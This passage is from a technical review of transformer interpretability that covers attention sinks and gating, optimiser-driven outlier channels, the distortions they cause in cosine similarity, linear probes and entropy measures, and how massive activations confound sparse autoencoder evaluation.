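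Some sinks remain in gated models. When Kim, Shin and Park inserted an end-of-text token into the input, it was still the most attended token in 71% to 99% of cases in the gated model, although it received only 4% to 9% of the attention, compared with 18% to 24% without the gate. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained with a gate, off-switch sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, while broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. It is unknown whether the same shift occurs in language models, so an analyst should not assume that a stripe in a gated model's attention map is harmless.

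The evidence is also limited in scope. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the Qwen results cover full softmax attention with contexts of at most 128,000 tokens, whereas newer deployed models use other forms of attention and longer contexts.

### Head dimension and context length

Head dimension also affects how many sinks form. Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept the number of heads at 32 and found that increasing the head dimension from 8 to 128 raised the share of heads with a sink from 4.1% to 46.0% and the largest activation from 291 to 3,818. They attribute this to a larger head having more room to keep the sink's key apart from all the others.

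Using small heads to avoid sinks raises perplexity, though. Even with more heads to keep the total size constant, 8-dimensional heads gave a perplexity of 10.7, compared with 10.1 for the standard size, and 11.0% of them still had a sink. A gate leaves fewer sinks without raising perplexity.

Changing the training context had a stranger effect. The researchers computed the loss only at later positions in each sequence, so the model was never trained to predict from a short context.

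| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Sinks became rare, but massive activations grew up to eleven times larger. Sandwich norm reduced the activations but left the sinks. A team can't treat either one as a sign of the other, so it has to measure both.

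Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text. When a head with a sink is active, it attends mostly to recent tokens, and the sink lets it ignore distant ones. Training with a loss that doesn't reward good predictions in the first thousand tokens makes little sense for a general model.

### What a gate changes for an analyst

Gates add an input-dependent multiplication to the path through every head, but a head with a sink already contains one. With a single sink and a single other token, the weight on the other token is $\sigma(s-s_{\text{sink}})$, which is a sigmoid gate inside the softmax. An explicit gate moves most of the switching to a number that the analyst can record directly. The gate's input is a linear function of the normalised vector, so once the normalisation scale is frozen, the analyst can also trace which earlier components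 closed the gate.

The number of gate values per head matters more. For a fixed attention pattern, an ordinary head applies the matrix $W_OW_V$ to what it reads, and researchers can study that matrix without running the model. A per-head gate only rescales this matrix, while a per-coordinate gate changes it to $W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(g_i)\,W_V$, where $g_i$ holds the gate values, so the head applies a different matrix at every token. The per-head gate therefore looks like the better choice for a team that plans to inspect its model. In Qwen's comparison, its perplexity was 0.03 higher and its MMLU score 0.8 points lower than with the per-coordinate gate, but it still beat the plain model on both.

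Gates also create a new way to misread attention maps. In a plain model, a stripe at the first token often shows that a head is off. In a gated model, a head that is off may show an ordinary pattern, such as 90% on "Colosseum", while its gate multiplies the result by 0.01. This must be common, since the average per-head gate value in Qwen's model was 0.17. Maps of gated models should therefore show the attention weights multiplied by the gate. A sink term avoids the problem because it makes the attention weights themselves small when the head is off.

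Patching results also depend on whether the patch is applied before or after the gate. If a researcher patches in a head's pre-gate output from another run, and the gate is closed in the target run, the patch will have no effect even if the head matters. Patching after the gate also copies the gate's effect from the other run. Patching at both points separates the effect of what the head read from the effect of whether its gate was open.

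Attribution patching will miss heads that a patch would switch on, because the gradient through a closed gate is almost zero. Softmax sinks saturate in the same way, so this problem occurs with or without gates.

Almost no studies directly compare interpretability tools on gated and ungated models. Kim, Shin and Park did so by training linear probes to predict the next token from each layer of two Qwen models with about a billion parameters, one with a gate and one without. After one pass through the data, the probes on layers 8 to 28 of the ungated model did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary, while those on the gated model were far less affected. Rescaling every channel to a standard size closed most of the gap, and leaving out the first token or training the probes for longer closed nearly all of what remained. Both models contained about the same amount of information about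 the next token, but the gate made it easier to extract.

No published study appears to compare activation patching, circuit finding or sparse autoencoders on matched gated and ungated language models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) runs a similar test for a different change to attention. It trains GPT-2 further so that each head attends to few tokens, then uses activation patching on both the original and the sparse model. On one prompt, 9 heads explained the sparse model's behaviour, compared with 61 for the original. The Qwen team has released its gated models, so researchers could run the same comparison for gates without training new models at that scale.

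## Outlier channels, the optimiser and probing

In the probing experiment on the two Qwen models, rescaling every channel to a standard size closed most of the gap, which can only happen if some channels are far larger than others. This is true of most trained transformers, although nothing in the architecture's equations accounts for it. The optimiser appears to be the main cause. The consequences differ for linear probes, similarity measures and attempts to read single channels.

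### Why theory treats all channels alike

The claim that one can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour is easy to check. Take any rotation $R$ and change the stream, and the matrices that read from it and write to it, as follows:

$$h \to Rh, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}R^\top, \qquad W_{\text{write}} \to R\,W_{\text{write}}$$

$R^\top R$ is the identity, so $W_{\text{read}}R^\top R h = W_{\text{read}}h$ and each block receives the same input as before. Normalisation hardly changes this, because a rotation preserves length, which leaves RMSNorm's divisor the same, and RMSNorm's per-channel gains fold into the next matrix. LayerNorm's mean subtraction singles out one direction, $(1,1,\dots,1)$, but all channels contribute to it equally.

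Real transformers have a few channels that stay very large at most tokens. If the feature directions learned in training were unrelated to the channel axes, each feature would instead put about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length into each of the $d$ channels, or about 1/36 in a model with 1,280 channels.

These outlier channels differ from massive activations. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) count a channel as an outlier if its median value over many texts falls among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. They found between 4 and 38 outliers in the last layers of eight models with 3,584 to 5,120 channels. The same layers contained no massive activations, which are most prominent in middle layers.

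### Anthropic's rotation experiments

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed a test for special channels that needs no threshold. It treats the $d$ channel values of one token as a sample and computes their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are:

$$\kappa(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^4}{\Big(\frac1d\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2\Big)^2}$$

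If features point in random directions, the channel values follow a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. A much higher average kurtosis over many tokens means that the channel axes are special. An average of 3 is weaker evidence that they are not, because normally distributed feature strengths can also produce it. In a model of width $d$, a vector with a single non-zero channel has a kurtosis of about $d$, so a value of 300 is more extreme in a narrow model than in a wide one.

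Their 200-million-parameter model failed the test. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 channels reached values above 6 somewhere in the test batch, and kurtosis was far above 3. Randomly rotating the same activations reduced kurtosis to almost exactly 3, as the theory predicts.

They then ruled out LayerNorm and floating-point rounding errors as causes. To test LayerNorm, they trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for all channels and so treats every direction alike. The loss was the same and the tails were, if anything, heavier. To test rounding errors, they rotated all the weights of a trained model, and the loss barely changed from about 3.02.

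The most informative experiment trained models that multiplied the vector by a fixed random rotation every time a block read from or wrote to the residual stream. One model used the same rotation for all blocks, and another used a different one for every read and write. Both reached the same loss as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of both residual streams was almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks computed in, while with independent rotations only small tails remained there. Transformers evidently don't need special channels to perform well, but layers that share a set of axes develop them together.

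Elhage and colleagues identified Adam, the standard optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for every weight, as the most likely cause of the outlier channels. Their conclusion was provisional because they had reached it by elimination.

### Adam against optimisers that ignore the axes

Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of its square, and changes the weight by

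$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

Adam's first step is roughly $-\eta$ times the sign of the gradient, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(3, 0.1)$. Adam's step is then proportional to $-(1, 1)$, which points 43 degrees away from the negative gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes $(3, 0)$ and Adam steps exactly along the negative gradient. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps along the negative gradient with either set of axes.

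*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares optimisers directly by training GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. The models in this table use a single-gain RMSNorm and a softmax with an extra 1 in its denominator.

| Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
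| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |

RMSProp, like Adam, divides by a running average of squared gradients, and it also produces outliers. The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, so they are an imperfect comparison on their own. OrthoAdam provides a better one. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, runs ordinary Adam on the result and rotates the step back, so it differs from Adam only in the axes it uses. With the same number of training steps and nearly the same perplexity, kurtosis fell from 140 with Adam to 3 with OrthoAdam.

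Changing the optimiser alone did not prevent outliers. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but returned to RMSNorm with one gain per channel, kurtosis rose to 381. It was 188 with LayerNorm and 323 with the ordinary softmax. Anthropic's experiment had shown that outliers can appear under Adam even without per-channel gains. This experiment shows that per-channel gains are enough to produce them under OrthoAdam, so a team that wants equal channels has to address both the optimiser and the gains.

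Longer runs of the 130-million-parameter design, in which kurtosis was measured separately at the first token, help distinguish outlier channels from massive activations. Changing only the softmax cut kurtosis from 515 to 175 at the first token but left it almost unchanged at the other tokens, at about 144 compared with 142. Changing only the optimiser cut it from 142 to 20 at the other tokens but only from 515 to 446 at the first. Kaul and colleagues conclude that first-token attention and outlier channels are unrelated. That may be too strong, because in a Llama-style model of the same size OrthoAdam alone changed neither number, while the two changes together brought both below 7.

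A later study, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), suggests how Adam keeps large channels large. It measured how strongly training pushes up the size of the weights that write to such channels. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradient's push was about a hundredth of what would balance weight decay. But because these gradients are small and persistent, Adam divides them by an equally small number, and after that division the push exceeded the decay.

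Milder changes to training also help. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that kurtosis grew more slowly in a 130-million-parameter model after lowering the learning rate, raising Adam's $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$, or switching to SOAP, an optimiser that rescales gradients by matrix instead of weight by weight.

### Muon and outlier-free pretraining

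Optimisers like SOAP are expensive, and SGD is slow. Muon is a cheaper alternative that several labs now use. It takes the gradient matrix $G$ of a weight matrix, after averaging over recent steps, and makes all its singular values equal:

$$G = U\Sigma V^\top \;\mapsto\; UV^\top$$

If we rotate the residual stream by $R$, the gradient $G$ of a matrix that writes to it becomes $RG$, and Muon's update changes from $UV^\top$ to $RUV^\top$. The update rotates with the stream, so Muon has no preferred axes. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured Muon's speed at 97.9% of Adam's, compared with 75.5% for Shampoo, a relative of SOAP.

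They trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table gives excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.

| Training recipe | Perplexity | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.4 | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 11.4 | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for everything | 11.7 | 361.35 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, single-gain RMSNorm | 11.2 | 66.69 |
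| The same plus embedding projections | 11.2 | 0.04 |

The second row shows the usual way to use Muon, which barely helps. Adam still trains the embedding table, which provides the first vector of every residual stream, so it can still favour particular channels. Park and colleagues kept Adam there for speed, but added a learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding to spread large values over many channels. After training, these matrices are merged into the embedding and unembedding, so the finished model has a standard layout. Outliers still did not appear in a run of one trillion tokens, and the recipe added about 2% to training time.

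A survey by Su and colleagues credits Muon with preventing extreme activations, but this is true only of the full recipe. In current practice, Adam often still trains most of the parameters. *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026) describes a model with 286 million parameters, of which Muon trains 85 million, and one with 6.4 billion, of which it trains 1.6 billion. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that a Muon variant trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but this does not show that Kimi K2 has no outlier channels.

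Switching to Muon after pretraining looks even less reliable. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam in fine-tuning on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and tied on two.

Most of this work aims to improve quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, and the papers measure success by how well the models quantise. No study appears to have run the same interpretability tools on matched models with and without outlier channels. The two trillion-token models that Park and colleagues trained, one with Adam and one with the full recipe, could be used for this comparison.

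### What outlier channels encode

Models often use the outlier channels in their last layer, though such channels could also be a harmless by-product of training. Macocco and colleagues set these channels to zero in eight models and measured how often each model still predicted the next word correctly. In Pythia-12B, zeroing 36 of 5,120 channels cut accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

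The affected models also began to predict a wider range of words. When the researchers instead kept only the outlier channels, Pythia-12B mostly predicted a few common tokens such as "the" and "a". These channels' contribution is almost constant. They add about 5 to the logit of "the" even where the model correctly predicts "States", and the other channels have to outweigh that. In Pythia-12B this function appeared after about 3,000 to 4,000 training steps.

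Five of the eight models followed this pattern. Removing the outliers reduced performance by less than half a percentage point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. It reduced performance a great deal in StableLM-12B, but the outliers there had no link to frequent words. The experiment also used zero ablation. Setting the channels to their averages would probably do much less damage, since they seem to matter mainly for their constant part.

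Which channels become large is partly chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three training seeds of Pythia-410M and found no overlap between the three largest channels at the sink token, so a finding about channel 357 in one model can't be assumed to hold for channel 357 in a retrained copy. In the seed they followed through training, the three largest channels had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The input matters less than training does. *TWEO* (2025) reports that a trained Qwen2.5-0.5B produces extreme values even when its input is random noise, whereas an untrained model given real text produces none.

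### How one channel takes over cosine similarity

Researchers often use cosine similarity to ask whether two activations mean similar things. It is a sum over channels, and channel $i$ contributes

$$\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A three-channel model with an outlier first channel might represent four words like this: cat $(102,1,1)$, dog $(98,1,1)$, car $(102,-1,-1)$ and bus $(98,-1,-1)$. The last two channels separate animals from vehicles. The first is near 100 and varies for a reason unrelated to that distinction. Standardising subtracts each channel's mean, here $(100,0,0)$, and divides by its standard deviation, here $(2,1,1)$. Cat then becomes $(1,1,1)$, dog $(-1,1,1)$ and car $(1,-1,-1)$.

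| Pair | Raw cosine | Mean subtracted | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1.0000 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cat and car | 0.9996 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The raw vectors all look alike, and the first channel accounts for 99.98% of the similarity between cat and dog. Subtracting the mean makes the comparison worse in this example, because the first channel also varies more than the others and then determines the similarity ranking. Cat comes out closer to dog only after standardising.

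In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found the same problem in real models. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of 768 channels accounted for 97% of the average similarity between random words. In one late layer of XLNet, a single channel accounted for more than 99%. They then compared the models' similarities with human ratings of word pairs. Standardising improved the match in nearly every layer, while subtracting the mean alone left the match poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. After standardising, late layers did about as well as middle ones, so earlier studies' conclusion that late layers represent word meaning poorly was largely an artefact of a few channels.

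A channel's share of the cosine similarity is also a poor guide to its importance to the model. When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single channels in the last layer of GPT-2, removing the ones that dominated the similarity barely changed the predictions. This is consistent with the large effects that Macocco and colleagues found, because they zeroed whole groups of channels in newer models.

In a 2026 forum post, Guda reports that the unembedding direction of the predicted token lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the residual stream varies most, and treats this as a second kind of privileged structure. The angle is weak evidence for that, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. But it is a reason not to equate variance with relevance to the output.

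Removing outlier channels during training may not repair cosine similarity. Rotating two vectors together leaves their cosine unchanged, so a dominant direction can still distort cosine similarity when it is spread over all the channels, even though kurtosis is then low. If we rotate the example so that the large direction becomes $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$, the standard deviations of the three channels all lie between about 1.2 and 1.6. Standardising then divides the channels by similar numbers, and cat again comes out closer to car. Finding the dominant directions with principal component analysis and rescaling or removing them fixes this. In *Beyond Outliers*, which compared models trained with six optimisers, kurtosis also failed to predict how much quantisation would damage them.

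### Linear probes and readings of single channels

Outlier channels affect probes less than they affect cosine similarity, because a probe can learn a small weight for a large channel. Channel scale still matters in practice because probes have a weight penalty or stop training early. It would make no difference with an exact fit and no penalty.

Suppose two channels carry the same information about a label, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the other of 1. The first needs a weight 100 times smaller to have the same effect, so its penalty on squared weights is 10,000 times smaller, and the probe will rely on it almost exclusively. The loss also curves about 10,000 times more steeply along the first weight, so a gradient descent step small enough to be stable there is far too small for the second. This fits the Qwen result, where longer training also helped the ungated model's probes.

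Probes that skip the fitting are more fragile. A common method subtracts the average activation for unfavourable reviews from the average for favourable ones and uses the result as the sentiment direction. With 100 reviews of each kind, a channel with a standard deviation of 100 shows a difference of about $100\sqrt{2/100}\approx14$ by chance alone, which is much larger than a real difference of 1 in a useful channel.

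Interpreting single channels is the riskiest of the three. The rotation experiments showed that a model can do without special channels, and the comparison of seeds showed that which channels become special is arbitrary. An outlier channel may still have a describable function in a particular model, such as favouring frequent words, but there is little reason to expect an ordinary channel to have any meaning. MLP neurons are different because they form a privileged basis.

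### Compression in the middle layers

Massive activations distort another common measurement, the number of directions that a layer uses. Stack the vectors of all $T$ tokens into a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_j$, and compute

$$H(X)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j, \qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

This entropy is high when the vectors spread over many directions and close to zero when one direction dominates. In many models it drops sharply in the middle layers, which researchers have interpreted as the model compressing its information.

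*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* traces the drop to the first token. If that token's vector has squared length $M$ and the others have a total of $R$, then

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. When $M$ is enormous, one singular value must dominate. In Pythia-410M this bound nearly equals the measured values in the middle layers. Removing the MLP output that creates the massive activation in LLaMA3 8B kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, where it otherwise fell to 0.02.

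The result explains the measurement well, but it doesn't show that the other tokens are compressed. Suppose 100 token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Their entropy is $\ln 100\approx4.6$. If the first grows to length 100, the entropy falls to 0.10, although the other 99 have not changed. An analyst studying the other tokens should leave the first one out of the matrix.

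The paper also reports that linear probes trained on each layer did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where the entropy is lowest. It suggests that compression helps the probes by discarding irrelevant detail. That is possible, but low entropy and good probe performance could coincide for other reasons, such as late layers shifting towards predicting the next token. Training the same probes on the model without its massive activation would be a more direct test.

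### Checks before probing a new model

These checks need only a few thousand tokens of ordinary text and no retraining.

1. Record the mean, standard deviation and median of every channel at every layer, keeping the first token and any other tokens with massive activations apart. In Pythia-12B most of the last layer's outlier channels are not outliers in earlier layers, so a list made at one layer does not carry over.

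2. Compute the kurtosis per token, then again after a random rotation. The second figure should be about 3, and a much higher first figure means that the axes are special. Look at the largest principal components as well, since a dominant direction can hide from this test.

3. Leave out the tokens with massive activations before computing the statistics for standardising. If a channel is 2,557 at the first of 100 tokens and near zero at the rest, its standard deviation is about 254, and dividing by that would erase whatever the channel contains at ordinary tokens.

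4. Train the probe on standardised activations, then convert it back before using its direction in the model. If $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights and bias, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the channel means and standard deviations, the equivalent probe on raw activations has weights $w_i/\sigma_i$ and bias $b-\sum_i w_i\mu_i/\sigma_i$.

5. Train the probe again without the outlier channels, and once more on those channels alone. If they are enough by themselves, check whether the two classes differ in word frequency, punctuation or position, because the probe may have learned that difference and not the intended one.

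6. Report any cosine similarity next to the average for random pairs of tokens from the same layer. A similarity of 0.95 means little in a layer where random pairs average 0.9.

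## Training sparse autoencoders on models with massive activations

A linear probe can give an oversized channel a small weight, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct the whole vector, and squared error counts the largest values most. Massive activations are the extreme case. Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that normalisation turns the tokens that have them into nearly identical vectors, which therefore contain little information about the text. Massive activations still distort the two measures researchers most often use to judge an SAE, which are the share of variance it explains and the damage from deleting one of its features.

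### Important features that do not recur

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They recorded the residual stream after the middle layer on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, subtracted the mean, and trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each token (here $k = 64$). They used five random seeds for most models and two for Llama-3.1-70B.

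In these activations, the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the vectors vary most, accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. Massive activations produce this direction. Only 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens have extremely long vectors, but that is enough to give PC1 97% of the variance.

To rank the features by importance, Delisle and Tan fed the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, deleted one feature at a time and recorded how much the loss rose. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. One would expect the most important features to recur most often, since the model and its data ought to determine them most strongly.

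| Model | PC1's share of variance | All features that recur | Top 50 that recur | Top 50, PC1 bypassed | Top 50, aligned features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
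| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |

The last two columns show the results of two repairs explained below. In Llama-3.1-70B, 38% of the top 50 features recurred, compared with 56% of all features. One-to-one matching changed GPT-2's figure by less than 0.3 percentage points. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter rule that also requires the encoder directions to match. No one appears to have independently replicated the experiment yet.

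Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) seem to report the reverse in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their initial weights. Deleting a random selection of the features that recurred in nearly every run did far more damage than deleting four times as many features that recurred in almost none.

The two results are compatible. Gerasimov and colleagues averaged over features drawn at random, whereas the top 50 features in Delisle and Tan's experiment make up less than 2% of the GPT-2 dictionary. Over the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also find a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence. The data probably differed too. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs explain 89% of the variance, close to the 86% that Delisle and Tan's explain outside PC1, so massive activations may have had little weight in Gerasimov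 and colleagues' sample.

### How one direction gets many reconstructions

Take only the PC1 part of a token's vector, $x = a v$, where $v$ has length 1 and $a$ is positive. One feature with direction $v$ and strength $a$ reconstructs it exactly. So do two features that lean to opposite sides of $v$:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

Here $u$ is any unit vector orthogonal to $v$. The two directions sum to $2\cos\theta\, v$, so giving each feature a strength of $a/(2\cos\theta)$ reconstructs $x$ exactly. Since $\theta$ and $u$ are both free, there are infinitely many exact solutions. TopK limits the number of active features but not their strength, so the training objective has the same value for all of these solutions.

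With $a = 100$ and $\theta = 60°$, the two features point along $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$ in the plane of $v$ and $u$, and each has a strength of 100. Their components along $u$ cancel. Another run might instead use a direction perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$, and its features would have a cosine of 0.25 with the first run's features, even though both runs reconstruct the vector perfectly.

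Suppose two features contribute $(50, 87)$ and $(50, -87)$, which sum to the correct value, $(100, 0)$. Deleting the first leaves $(50, -87)$, which is wrong in both coordinates. Deleting both leaves $(0, 0)$, which has no error in the second coordinate. Each feature therefore seems very important on its own, partly because deleting it alone stops the second coordinates from cancelling.

Delisle and Tan call such features tiles and found between 38 and 106 of them in each model. They measure a feature's alignment as its squared cosine with PC1. Tiles have intermediate alignment, with a lower bound of 0.01 to 0.03, and at most 2.6% of them recur. Features with lower alignment recur at the ordinary rate. A feature with an alignment of at least 0.6 recurs in every run, but half of the dictionaries have no such feature.

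To test the cancellation account, they deleted only the part of each top-50 feature perpendicular to PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This caused 97.5% of the damage that deleting whole features did in GPT-2 and 92% in Qwen, but only 71% in Llama-3.1-8B, where the account fits less well. In GPT-2, the damage seems to fall mainly on the prediction made at the first token. When they excluded that prediction from the ranking, recurrence among the top 50 features rose from 5.5% to 70% with the same dictionaries.

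The type of ablation matters here, as it does for whole activations. Replacing a tile with its average has almost the same effect as zeroing it, because a feature that fires on 1% of tokens has an average close to zero. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each non-zero strength with another non-zero strength of the same feature, which keeps most of the cancellation. Recurrence then rose to 83% among GPT-2's top 50 but reached only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

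Similar ambiguity exists outside PC1. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data in which some features shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features, which recurred only about 25% of the time. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that an SAE can slightly lower its loss by covering one multi-dimensional feature with many rarely active SAE features. Repairing PC1 therefore can't make a whole dictionary reproducible. After the repair, between 44% and 68% of all features recurred, about the same as before.

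### Correcting the variance explained

Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance, and call everything at right angles to PC1 the content. Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, and less than 0.3% of their total error lies along it. Dropping the first term gives

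$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

For GPT-2, $w$ is 0.970 on the training data, so the correction factor is $1/0.030 \approx 33$. On the test text, $w$ is 0.9685 and the factor is 31.7. Multiplying the total FVU on the test text, 0.0044, by this factor gives a content FVU of 0.14, so the SAE leaves 14% of the content variance unexplained even though it explains 99.6% of the total variance.

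The gap is much larger in Qwen-2.5-7B, where $w$ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. A total FVU of 0.00037 means that 99.96% of the variance is explained, but 33% of the content is unexplained.

The shortcut matched direct measurements to within 0.2% in all nine models tested, but it needs an accurate $w$ from the same tokens. Rounding Qwen's share to 0.999 would raise the factor to 1,000. The shortcut also fails when the SAE reconstructs PC1 badly. It is safer to remove PC1 from both the errors and the activations and compute the ratio directly:

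$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (I - vv^\top)(x-\hat x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (I - vv^\top)(x-\bar x)\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar x$ is the mean activation.

Even the length of the test passages can change the uncorrected score. Delisle and Tan evaluated a published SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of 128 tokens and of 2,049 tokens. The total FVU, where lower is better, rose from 0.024 on the short passages to 0.119 on the long ones, while the content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178. Short passages contain proportionally more first tokens, which raise PC1's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs on passages of at most 128 tokens, so the problem may be milder for SAEs trained on long contexts.

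A low content FVU doesn't prove that an SAE has learned the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

### Centring and dead features

Outlier channels cause a different problem for SAEs. Because they are large at most tokens, they mainly shift the mean of the activations. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this shift can leave features dead, meaning that they never fire. Before training, the input to feature $i$ is

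$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

where $w_i$ holds its encoder weights and $\mu$ is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every token. If it is very negative, no token can bring the sum above zero, and the feature receives no gradient that could change it. With random initial weights, the probability of this is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

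where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ holds the channels' standard deviations, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 tokens. At $\gamma = 1$, about one feature in 100,000 starts dead. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value in the protein model AlphaFold3, 39% do. TopK makes matters worse, because the features that align best with the mean take every available place. In AlphaFold3, 98% of features were dead before training, and subtracting the mean cut this to under 5%.

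Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model in their main comparison, so the problem is most serious in protein and vision models. Centring takes little compute, so it is worth doing on language models anyway. It doesn't remove massive activations, though, because a huge value at one token in a hundred shifts the mean by only a hundredth of its size.

### Repairs, in the order to try them

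A team should first centre the activations and measure how much of the variance the first principal component (PC1) explains, because some layers need no repair. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, for example, PC1 explains only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recur. If PC1's share is high, the team should consider a repair.

1. Leave out the first position and measure the share again. It falls from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7%, and in Pythia-1.4B at 92%, because later tokens also have massive activations. The Llama result depends on its start-of-text token. Without that token, PC1 keeps 91% of the variance after the first position is gone.

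2. Filter by norm, for example by dropping every token whose vector is more than ten times the median length. This catches massive activations wherever they occur. The resulting SAE is useless on the tokens it never saw, so anyone who inserts its reconstructions into the model has to keep the original activations there. On the remaining tokens, filtering made almost no difference to the content error in GPT-2 and raised it from 0.28 to 0.34 in Qwen.

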